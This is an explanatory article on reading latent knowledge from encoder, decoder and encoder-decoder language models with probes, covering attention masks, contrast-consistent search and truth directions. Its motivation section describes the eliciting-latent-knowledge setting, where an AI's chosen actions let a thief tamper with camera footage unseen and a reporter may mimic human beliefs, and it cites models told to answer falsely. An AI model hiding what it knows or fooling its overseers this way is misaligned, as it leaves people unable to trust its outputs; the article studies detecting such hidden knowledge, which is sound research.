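# Reading latent knowledge from encoder, decoder and encoder-decoder language models

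## Three model designs and what it means to read their knowledge

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict words from large amounts of text. Most use the transformer, an architecture introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017). They come in three main designs: an encoder reads a whole text at once, a decoder reads it from left to right, and an encoder-decoder combines the two. All three turn a statement such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" into a large set of vectors, and a simple classifier can often predict from these vectors whether the statement is true. Researchers hope to use such classifiers to recover a model's knowledge about the world, including knowledge that its output omits or misstates. But the designs handle text differently enough that a classifier that works on one may fail on another, or may work only at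 a different place in the text.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new vector for every token, such as "Chicago" or "is". The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In the original transformer, each hidden state had 512 numbers, and each half of the model had six layers.

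Within a layer, a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. From the states of the layer below, it computes three vectors for each token $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

$$y_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

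Here $d_k$ is the length of the queries and keys. If the query at "Chicago" matches the key at "Canada" well, much of the value at "Canada" goes into the new state at "Chicago". Only attention can move information from one token to another, and a designer can block this for chosen pairs of tokens with a mask. The mask sets the pair's score inside the exponential to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero.

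### Encoders, decoders and encoder-decoders

The designs differ in which tokens may attend to which, and in what the model learns to predict.

An encoder has no such mask, so every token can attend to every other. The best-known example is *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Training an encoder to predict the next word makes no sense, because that word is already in its input. Devlin and colleagues instead hid 15% of the tokens and trained the model to restore them from the words on both sides, a method called masked language modelling. BERT also puts a special token in front of every text, and that token's last hidden state serves as a summary for classification. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are later encoders.

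BERT's summary token would be useless in a decoder, where a causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones. Because the summary token comes first, its state would be the same for every text. The mask allows a simple training task, in which the model predicts the next token at every position without being able to see it. The GPT and Llama models are decoders. In most other respects, encoders and decoders can be nearly identical. Devlin and colleagues built the smaller BERT to match the size of OpenAI's first GPT, with the attention mask as nearly the only difference in architecture.

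An encoder-decoder such as T5 has two stacks of layers. The encoder half reads the input without a causal mask. The decoder half writes the output from left to right under a causal mask, and an extra attention step lets each of its positions draw on all the encoder half's final states. Training T5 involves deleting short stretches of text. If "for inviting" and "last" are cut from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the encoder half reads what remains and the decoder half writes the missing words.

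The mask alone makes a measurable difference. The T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), compares two single-stack models of the same size and training objective. One used a causal mask throughout, while the other used it only for the output. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the first averaged 74.7 and the second 81.8. These were 12-layer models fine-tuned for each task, so we can infer little about today's large decoders from the size of the gap, but the result does show that a causal mask can make the states of an input text less informative than they could be.

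Recent masked diffusion language models, such as LLaDA and Dream, generate text with bidirectional attention rather than a causal mask. They start from masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, so a word near the start of the text can draw on words already filled in near the end.

### What each position can draw on

The Chicago sentence comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which pairs it with a true version about Toronto. If each word is one token, the vector for "Chicago" that enters a decoder's first layer depends only on the word and its position. In that layer, the causal mask lets the position draw only on "The", "city", "of" and "Chicago". In the second layer, it draws on the first-layer states of those same four words, which contain no information from later words. The same is true of every layer above. The hidden state at "Chicago" is therefore identical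 whether the text continues with "is in Canada" or "is in Illinois", and a classifier at that position would have to give the true and false statements the same score.

| Model, or half of a model | State at "Chicago" can draw on | State at "in" can draw on | State at "Canada" can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | the whole statement | the whole statement | the whole statement |
| Decoder | "The city of Chicago" | "The city of Chicago is in" | "The city of Chicago is in Canada" |
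| Encoder-decoder, encoder half reading the statement | the whole statement | the whole statement | the whole statement |
| Encoder-decoder, decoder half writing the statement | all of the input text, and "The city of Chicago" | all of the input text, and "The city of Chicago is in" | all of the input text, and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" |

The decoder's state at "Chicago" may well contain the fact that Chicago is in the United States, and its state at "in" may contain a guess at the next word. Unless the same claim appeared earlier in the text, neither state can contain a judgment of whether the claim is true, because the claim is not yet complete. That judgment can appear from "Canada" onward. Marks and Tegmark patched in states from another run and found a group of states, at the last word and the full stop, that affect a Llama-2 model's answer.

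In an encoder, every position can reflect the whole statement after the first attention layer. But training determines what information attention actually moves, so the model's verdict on the statement need not be represented at "Chicago". The decoder half of an encoder-decoder is a mixed case. If the statement is in the input, the decoder half can draw on all of it before it generates its first word.

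### Latent knowledge

Researchers look inside a model because its answer to a question is an output, and outputs can differ from what the model has computed internally. Even so, EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that some form of asking the model is the most common approach.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and gave its standard example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A prediction model uses a camera's view and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To predict that footage correctly, the model has to represent the tampering somewhere. The task is to extract that information from the model, since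 the footage doesn't reveal it.

An obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language. It can be trained on cases so simple that people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do perfectly in that training. The "direct translator" reports what the predictor has worked out, while the "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the video. They disagree only where the video fools people, which is exactly where a reporter would be useful. Mistakes in the human labels give the simulator an advantage, because it copies them and so fits the data better. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

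Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, described a similar problem for language models. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to earn high ratings from people may make errors the raters cannot catch. In both cases, the hidden states might hold more accurate information than the output. Latent knowledge is information a model holds about what is true, whether or not that information appears in its output. Using the term does not imply that models have beliefs. "Belief-like information" is a more careful term for information in the hidden states that tracks whether the model treats a statement as true.

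### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state $h$ and predicts some property of the text. A linear probe for truth has the form

$$p(h)=\sigma(\theta\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight from $\theta$, adds up the products and an offset $b$, and converts the total into a probability. The vector $\theta$ is a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

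Training such a probe does not change the language model. Marks and Tegmark, for instance, wrote labeled true and false statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", ran them through the model, and recorded the hidden state at one chosen token and layer. Logistic regression then finds the $\theta$ and $b$ that best fit the labels. A cruder method, which works about as well, sets $\theta$ to the average state of the true statements minus the average state of the false ones. Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search (CCS) does not need labels.

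A fair test uses statements that the probe was not trained on, preferably of a different kind. Among the city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability from the largest Llama-2 model, so a probe could score well by detecting probable text. In the negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in France"), the correlation is −0.63, and a probe that had learned to detect probable text would be wrong more often than right.

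Researchers report the result as accuracy or as AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a true statement with a false one, and the true one scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe classifies three of the five statements correctly, so its accuracy is 0.6. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off because it measures only how the scores are ordered. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

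Neither number means much without a comparison, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several. One baseline is always guessing the more common label. Another is a probe on a copy of the model with random weights, which often does surprisingly well. A further check, from Hewitt and Liang, retrains the probe on random labels that it could fit only by memorising. Complex probes tend to do well on these labels, so when one succeeds on the real task, it may have learned the task itself rather than read the answer from the model. Linear probes tend to do badly on the random labels, which is a good reason to prefer them.

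### Decodable information and used information

A probe is trained separately from the model, so even one that passes these checks shows only that the information is present in the hidden states, not that the model uses it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, illustrated this by training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these models with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did as well as on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the models started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to a little over 60% in most cases. These were older networks, not transformers, but the argument does not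 depend on that.

A more direct check is to delete the information and see how the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on from the hidden states, and repeated this with new probes until none could beat guessing. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, yet BERT's word-prediction accuracy stayed at 94% after that information was removed. Fine-grained part-of-speech information was about as easy to decode, at 90%, but removing it cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Removing the same number of random directions still left 56%, so the number of deletions alone does not explain the damage.

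Truth probes have the same problem. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied one on Gemma-2-9B, a decoder, with the model instructed to answer falsely. They split its hidden states into 16,384 learned features and ranked these twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and by how strongly it affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top hundred of each ranking shared only twelve features. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Deleting the same number that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, so the deletions pushed the model towards "False" rather than making it honest. The study covers one probe at one layer of one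 model, but its result is hard to dismiss because it concerns a truth probe on a modern decoder.

The gap also varies between decoders. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between broader and narrower concepts were linearly decodable in four models. The directions steered word predictions fairly well in two Llama models but only weakly in Qwen3 14B. Probes can also fail on states that affect the output. In the vision transformers studied in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), swapping some middle-layer states changed the model's count of objects, although probes could recover little about the count from those states. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a state has no effect on the output.

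A direction that the model does not use can still help detect false statements, provided it still tracks truth on new material. Claiming that the model itself treats a statement as true also requires evidence that the model uses the information.

### Other meanings of "encoder" and "decoder"

Here "encoder" always means a transformer with bidirectional attention, and "decoder" means one with a causal mask. The literature also uses these words in other ways. Tiwari and colleagues got their features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features. Its "encoder" and "decoder" are unrelated to attention masks. To "decode" a property usually means to read it out with a probe, which one can do with any design. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) contrasts this kind of "decoding probe" with an "encoding probe", which reconstructs hidden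 states from known properties of the input. Ravichander and colleagues use "sentence encoder" for any network that turns a sentence into one vector.

### Why the design matters for probing

Much of the early probing work used models with bidirectional attention. Elazar and colleagues studied BERT. Burns and colleagues looked for latent knowledge in six language models, of which two were encoders, three were encoder-decoders, and only GPT-J was a decoder. The models people now most want to read are decoders. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention methods, counts nearly all current frontier models as next-token predictors, and Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, write that work on large language models focuses almost exclusively on decoders. Encoders are still widely used (people downloaded the base version of BERT 90 million times in March 2025),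 but few people would worry about hidden knowledge in BERT.

Moving a probing recipe from DeBERTa or T5 to a Llama model changes both the attention pattern and the training objective, and usually the model's size and training data too. If the recipe then fails, we can't tell which change caused the failure. Weller and colleagues trained pairs of models that differ only in attention pattern and objective, which rules out size and training data as causes, but their largest models have only a billion parameters.

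## The view that the design decides what can be read

On one view, the same method for reading latent knowledge should not work on both encoders and decoders, because they compute their hidden states for different purposes. An encoder's states describe the input, while a decoder's are used to predict the next token. A good description of a statement includes whether it is true, but that information only sometimes helps to predict the next token. Belief-like information should therefore be cleaner in an encoder, and a probe that works there may find much less in a decoder.

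### Why the design might matter

The argument is easiest to see in an encoder-decoder model such as T5. Its decoder can access the input text only through the encoder's final states, so those states must contain everything the decoder needs from the text. The decoder uses the same states for every word of the output, so they can't be specialised for any one word. In GPT-J, by contrast, no later layer attends to the last layer's states, so the model uses them only to compute probabilities for the next token. If the text is a question followed by "Yes", and a line break nearly always comes next, the last-layer state at "Yes" could support a perfect prediction without containing any information about whether "Yes" was the right answer.

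Roger (2023) states this view most clearly in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, which reran some of Burns and colleagues' experiments. Roger speculated that UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with extra training in answering questions, builds up abstractions through its encoder half for the decoder half to use, and that GPT-J builds them too, but they are "used up" near the end of the network to predict tokens. This fits the finding that a distracting phrase after the answer could spoil a CCS probe on GPT-J's last layer but not one on UnifiedQA's encoder half. Roger recommended UnifiedQA for clean results and advised, "don't get too close to GPT models". Collin Burns basically agreed in the comments, but suggested also studying T5 and plain DeBERTa, since instruction tuning might affect the results.

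The attention pattern gives a second reason. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) argue that encoders are better at combining evidence scattered across a text, because a decoder has to pass it along from left to right. They fine-tuned small models on logic puzzles and then replaced the puzzles' words with random characters. On these altered puzzles, BERT scored 61% and Qwen3-1.7B, a decoder, scored 53%. With ordinary words, BERT scored 71% and Qwen3-1.7B scored 73%. GPT-5 solved every puzzle of both kinds without fine-tuning. These scores also measure the models' answers, not what a probe can find in their hidden states.

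Research on grammar offers a looser parallel. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles and found that bidirectional models tended to score higher than causal ones on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. This evidence concerns grammar rather than truth, and it again comes from a test of outputs.

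Most probes read the last token, where the causal mask matters only through its effect on earlier states, and this weakens the attention argument. The argument from purpose fits T5 better than a pure encoder such as DeBERTa, because masked language modelling also trains DeBERTa's last layer to predict a token, the one in the same position. Burns and colleagues note that if that token is not masked, the best guess is usually the token itself. The objective therefore doesn't force that state to describe the rest of the text.

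### How contrast-consistent search works

Most of the evidence on this view comes from CCS. CCS starts with a question with two possible answers and writes it out with each one, for example "Is Toronto in Canada? Yes" and "Is Toronto in Canada? No". The two texts form a contrast pair, $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$. The model processes both texts, and CCS records a hidden state for each, $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$.

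The two states differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. The first difference is useless and would be very easy for a classifier to find. Mean normalisation removes it by subtracting the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+)=\phi(x_i^+)-\mu^+,\qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-)=\phi(x_i^-)-\mu^-$$

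After this step the two groups have the same mean, and only the variation within each group remains. This variation should include whether the answer was correct.

A linear probe then turns each normalised state into a probability that the text is true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

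$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2,\qquad L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, as they should for opposite answers. The confidence loss is zero when the probe assigns at least one of the two texts a zero probability of being true.

Suppose the probe gives $p^+=0.9$ and $p^-=0.2$. Perfect consistency would require $p^+=0.8$, so the consistency loss is $0.1^2=0.01$. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is $0.2^2=0.04$, and the total is 0.05. A probe that always output 0.5 would have a confidence loss of 0.25 and no consistency loss, while one that always output 0 would have a consistency loss of 1 and no confidence loss. Roger worked out that the best constant output is 0.4, with a total loss of 0.2.

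To answer the question, CCS averages the two estimates that the answer is "yes":

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^++(1-p^-)\right]=\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9+0.8)=0.85$$

None of these steps uses a label, but the losses do not determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe could therefore separate true statements from false ones perfectly and still mistake the true group for the false one. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of assigning true and false to the groups on the test set and reported the better one, so no CCS result could fall below 50%. They also sketched a way to tell which group is which without labels. If two statements land in opposite groups, one must be true and the other false. The claim that both are true is therefore false, so the group it lands in is the false one.

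The confidence loss matters more than the consistency loss, even though the latter seems central to the method. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested each loss alone on Llama-2-7B. On statements about which country a city is in, the full method reached 99%, the confidence loss alone 98%, and the consistency loss alone 70%. On film reviews the figures were 87%, 81% and 60%. They found that the confidence loss favours directions along which the hidden states vary a lot, and in well-made contrast pairs truth is often one of those directions. Researchers who use CCS to compare designs are therefore largely comparing how prominent truth is in the hidden states, rather than whether the states contain that information.

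### Burns and colleagues' results by design

Burns and colleagues ran CCS on six models and ten datasets. The datasets cover sentiment, news topics, whether one sentence implies another, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They used 1,000 examples from each dataset, except one that had only 500, and trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They used about nine wordings per dataset. Unless they state otherwise, they take the hidden state from the last token in the last layer.

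Burns and colleagues gave encoder-only and decoder-only models the question and the proposed answer as one text. With the three encoder-decoders, they could read either half. To read the encoder, they put both question and answer into it and gave the decoder an empty string. To read the decoder, they put the question into the encoder and the answer into the decoder. They could not have read the encoder in this second arrangement because its input would have been the same for both answers. For each model they kept the half that generally gave the lower CCS loss, which was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0.

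They compared CCS with two other ways of getting an answer. The first, zero-shot prompting, takes the answer that the model gives the higher probability, and a calibrated version shifts the cut-off so that each answer is chosen half the time. Encoders can't easily answer questions this way, so both encoders had first been fine-tuned on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. The second is logistic regression on the same hidden states with the correct labels, which serves as a rough ceiling for CCS.

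| Model | States read from | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Supervised probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | encoder | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | encoder | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | decoder | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | encoder half | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | encoder half | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | decoder half | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

T0's training had included nine of the ten datasets, so its high scores mean little. Across the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% and calibrated zero-shot 67.2%. CCS accuracy also varied about half as much across wordings. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, so its direction was not specific to one task.

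These results give the view some support. GPT-J, the only pure decoder, came last in both the CCS and the supervised columns. It also came last with two simpler unsupervised methods, so its poor showing does not depend on the details of the CCS losses. One of these methods takes the direction along which the differences between paired states vary most, and it scored 60.8% on GPT-J, 77.0% on DeBERTa and 78.8% on UnifiedQA.

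RoBERTa does not fit this view well. It is an encoder, but its CCS score is only 0.4 points above that of GPT-J, a decoder, and Burns and colleagues put the standard error of such averages at up to 0.8 points. When they trained one probe on all ten datasets at once, GPT-J scored higher than RoBERTa, 62.1% to 60.1%. The gap between the two encoders is much larger, at 16 points. The six models also differ in size and fine-tuning, so even a clear split between encoders and decoders would have been hard to interpret.

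The supervised column also shows that GPT-J's last layer still holds a good deal of the information in linear form, which CCS fails to pick out. A linear probe trained with labels reaches 78.1% there, 16 points above CCS. The gap is slightly larger for RoBERTa and less than 8 points for DeBERTa. If the design is responsible, it seems to make truth less prominent rather than remove it.

### The two most telling tests

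Comparing the encoder and decoder of a single model, UnifiedQA, avoids the problem of different model sizes and training data. Burns and colleagues placed a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped the model would imitate the errors while still representing the right answers internally. Most of the models were barely affected, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on its encoder rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, while on its decoder it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the zero-shot accuracy.

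This is the best evidence for the view, because both readouts come from the same trained model and the same questions, and only the readout from the decoder, which writes the output, lost accuracy when the output did. Without the prefix, though, readouts from the two halves were almost equally accurate, so UnifiedQA's decoder is more easily disturbed than its encoder but does not generally lack the information.

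Burns and colleagues preferred a rival explanation, based on the position of the layers. The encoder half's last layer is in the middle of the whole network, while the decoder half's last layer is right before the output. States near the output may be fragile in any design, in which case the middle layers of GPT-J might be as robust as UnifiedQA's encoder half. The results for the other models do not favour encoders. With the prefix, CCS accuracy dropped from 78.5% to 75.4% on DeBERTa and only from 61.7% to 61.2% on GPT-J, though GPT-J had much less accuracy to lose.

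The prefix may not have misled the model in the intended way, either. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues report that a prefix of correct answers had similar effects, so the outputs may have worsened because the text was unusual rather than because it was false. They did find some sign of imitation. The prefix contains several numerical answers, and after it, many of UnifiedQA's most probable next words for film reviews were numbers. But that looks more like confusion than like working out the right answer and giving a wrong one. They did not test CCS on models that actively lie or deceive.

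The other test used a DeBERTa model trained only with masked language modelling. Burns and colleagues took Amazon reviews and moved the proposed label to the middle of the text, in a sentence saying that the following review was positive or negative. They masked nothing and read the state at the last token, as usual. At that position the model should mostly predict the word already there, which is unrelated to the label. CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy. The best method they found for getting an answer from the outputs, comparing the scores of "positive" and "negative" at the last token, was right 71.6% of the time.

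This is expected if an encoder's states describe the whole text. The last token's state had to reflect both the review and whether a label many words earlier matched it, even though predicting that token required neither. The fine-tuned version of DeBERTa scored about the same, which rules out fine-tuning as the source of the model's success on these reviews. However, sentiment is among the easiest of the ten tasks, and Burns and colleagues did not give the same prompt to a decoder. A decoder can do about as well on Amazon reviews when the answer comes at the end. Schouten and Bloem got 93% with CCS on a middle layer of Llama-2-7B.

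### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The six models Burns and colleagues tested date from 2019 to 2022, and GPT-J is a poor stand-in for current decoders. The most direct update is *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025), which applies CCS to 16 models, from BERT to Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Its statements are harmful or safe rather than false or true. For example, one pair contrasts the claim that women are unsuited to leadership with the claim that they excel at it.

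Their polarity-aware version of CCS does not change how the probe learns. It adds a check on whether the probe's scores make sense across a pair of opposed statements. Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gives four scores: $p_s^+$ and $p_s^-$ for the safe statement, and $p_h^+$ and $p_h^-$ for the harmful one. The contradiction index measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

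$$CI=p_s^+p_h^++p_s^-p_h^-$$

If the "Yes" scores are 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and the "No" scores are 0.08 and 0.86, the index is $0.129+0.069$, or about 0.20. If the probe gives both statements a high "Yes" score, 0.85 and 0.88, the index rises to about 0.77. A second measure, polar consistency, compares scores that should match, such as "Yes" to the safe statement and "No" to the harmful one. It is ideally close to zero, and it turns negative when the probe's scores contradict each other.

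Sadiekh and colleagues found that results varied less from layer to layer in encoders than in decoders, but were hardly better overall. The median accuracies differed by 0.009, or about one percentage point, and the medians of the other two measures differed by 0.016 and 0.023. At face value, this counts against the view that a model's design decides what can be read from it.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, though. It appears to cover only the models under two billion parameters, since its layer counts match theirs, and CCS did badly on most of these. Only 19% of their layers reached 62.5% accuracy on the two main datasets, so the medians may be close mainly because CCS failed on both designs. Among the larger models, 52% of layers reached that level, and an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B passed 80%, but all of these models were decoders. Sadiekh and colleagues also probed the designs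 at different positions, reading encoders at the first token and decoders at the last. Their three "encoder-decoders" are BERT-base checkpoints, so they did not test T5 or its relatives.

One of their controls suggests that the encoders' steadiness is not an advantage. They replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which destroys the opposition between many of the paired statements. In GPT-2 Large, the separation between harmful and safe statements collapsed, as it should if the probe had been tracking meaning. In a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on hate speech, the pattern stayed much the same. Sadiekh and colleagues call such representations more robust but possibly less discriminating. The probe on DeBERTa may simply have been responding to particular words.

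Other recent work with CCS covers decoders only, and the results depend heavily on the material. On Llama-2-7B, Schouten and Bloem got 99 to 100% on simple facts such as city locations, Spanish translations and comparisons of numbers. But they got only 59% on COPA, which tests cause and effect, and 54% on RTE, which tests whether one sentence implies another. Both datasets were among Burns and colleagues' ten, so the tasks, as well as the design, may have contributed to GPT-J's low average. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that CCS got 67% on school mathematics problems and 63% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, even with the best layer chosen for each. A rival method that also needs no human labels, and works from the model's own predictions, reached 77% and 91%, so CCS missed plenty of the knowledge in these models.

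A decoder with no special training in answering questions achieved the near-perfect scores on simple facts, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the view. A milder version could still be right if truth is usually less prominent in a decoder and CCS more often finds something else. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of failure in Llama 3.1 8B. They took political statements that could be sorted by either factual accuracy or political leaning, and specified in the prompt which they wanted. Most of the methods they tried sorted by leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy. They tested no encoders, so DeBERTa or T5 might have failed in the same way.

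## The view that findings carry over once the right state is read

On a rival view, GPT-J did badly because researchers probed the wrong hidden states. A decoder may represent the truth of a statement about as clearly as an encoder does, but only at certain tokens and most reliably in its middle layers, so a probe on the last layer can easily miss it. If so, a method developed on one architecture should work on another once the probe reads the right state.

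*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reply to one argument against this view, that truth is of little use for predicting the next token. True statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so a model can predict the rest of a passage better if it can tell which kind it is reading. A one-layer toy transformer trained on text with this pattern memorised individual facts within a few steps, then slowly learned to separate true from false statements along a line, and its predictions improved further. The paper also reports supporting evidence from pretrained models. This is only one way a truth direction could arise, and we can't infer from it how prominent the direction would be in a large model that tracks many other things.

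### Where a decoder keeps the verdict

The best-known evidence comes from Marks and Tegmark, who studied only decoders, the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wanted to study how a model represents truth rather than how many facts it has learned, so they used statements the models were very unlikely to get wrong. Besides the city statements, they used Spanish translations ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'"), comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, negated versions of the city and translation statements, and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or".

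They took some care to remove clues to whether a statement was true. False city statements mention each country about as often as true ones do, so an ending in "China" does not give away the answer. In the "and" statements, each half is true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, so the whole statement is true half the time. For harder tests, they used three messier datasets from earlier work, with claims about companies, general knowledge and assorted facts.

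To find the right state, they gave Llama-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the true version, with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and saved every hidden state. They reran the Chicago prompt many times, swapping in one state from the Toronto run each time, and recorded the difference between the log probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE".

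Three groups of states had a large effect:

- The states over the city's name probably just represent which city it is.
- The states at the end of the prompt contain the answer itself. Converting them directly into word predictions gives words like "true".
- The states over "Canada" and the full stop after it seem to summarise the statement.

Both prompts have the same words at the positions in the last group, so any difference between the two runs there must have arrived through attention. Patching can't show what the difference consists of, since these states might simply carry the city's name forward. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the states represent whether the statement is true, and used probes to test this.

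They mostly read the state over the full stop, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The last word is a worse choice because its state also reflects which word it is, and statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether true or false. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this problem in six small decoders. Without a full stop, a truth direction averaged an AUROC of 0.534 on the input vectors, before any layer had processed them. With a full stop, it scored exactly 0.5, the chance level expected at that stage.

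The right position to probe also varies between models and between kinds of text. In Llama-2-70B, the information gathered over the full stop for city statements but not for translations. A probe trained at one position may also not work at another. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained probes at an added true/false token and tested them on text without it. They still worked on Gemma-2-2b but were close to chance on Llama-3.2-3b. A probe's failure at one position is therefore poor evidence about the whole model.

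### The difference-in-means probe

Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression and CCS with the simpler difference in means, which needs no training. If $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are now the average states of the true and false statements, the direction and the probe are:

$$\theta_{\text{mm}}=\mu^+-\mu^-,\qquad p_{\text{mm}}(x)=\sigma(\theta_{\text{mm}}\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is a hidden state after subtracting the dataset's overall mean. For new statements of the same kind as the training data, they add a correction based on $\Sigma$, the covariance of the states within the true and false groups:

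$$p_{\text{mm}}^{\text{iid}}(x)=\sigma(\theta_{\text{mm}}\cdot\Sigma^{-1}x)$$

A small example shows what the correction does. Suppose each state has only two numbers, and true and false statements differ on average by $(2,0)$, so only the first number is related to truth. Suppose also that within each group the two numbers tend to rise and fall together:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}\theta_{\text{mm}}=\left(\tfrac{4}{3},-\tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

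The corrected probe subtracts some of the second number, which helps cancel noise in the first. This improves classification, but the probe's direction, $(4/3,-2/3)$, is no longer the direction in which true and false statements differ. Under some assumptions about the data, logistic regression finds this tilted direction too, so it can classify accurately and still be a poor guide to which direction the model uses.

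### Truth or likelihood

A decoder is trained to model the probability of text, so there is particular reason to worry that a "truth" probe on one really detects probable text. The ordinary translations can't distinguish the two, because truth and log probability have a correlation of 0.95 in them, even higher than in the cities. Negation makes the correlation negative, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". The correlation is −0.89 for negated translations and −0.63 for negated cities.

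Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text unrelated to facts that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely one. These probes did well on ordinary statements about translations but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Probes trained on both statements about cities and their negations did much better than these probes on negated statements about translations, so they detect more than probability.

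Training on both a statement and its opposite mattered a good deal. In Llama-2-13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate into true and false along opposite directions, so a probe trained on one kind would tend to get the other backwards. In Llama-2-70B they separate along a shared direction. Llama-2-7B groups comparisons by surface features, such as whether they contain "eighty". In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison generalised to statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy, with all three training methods.

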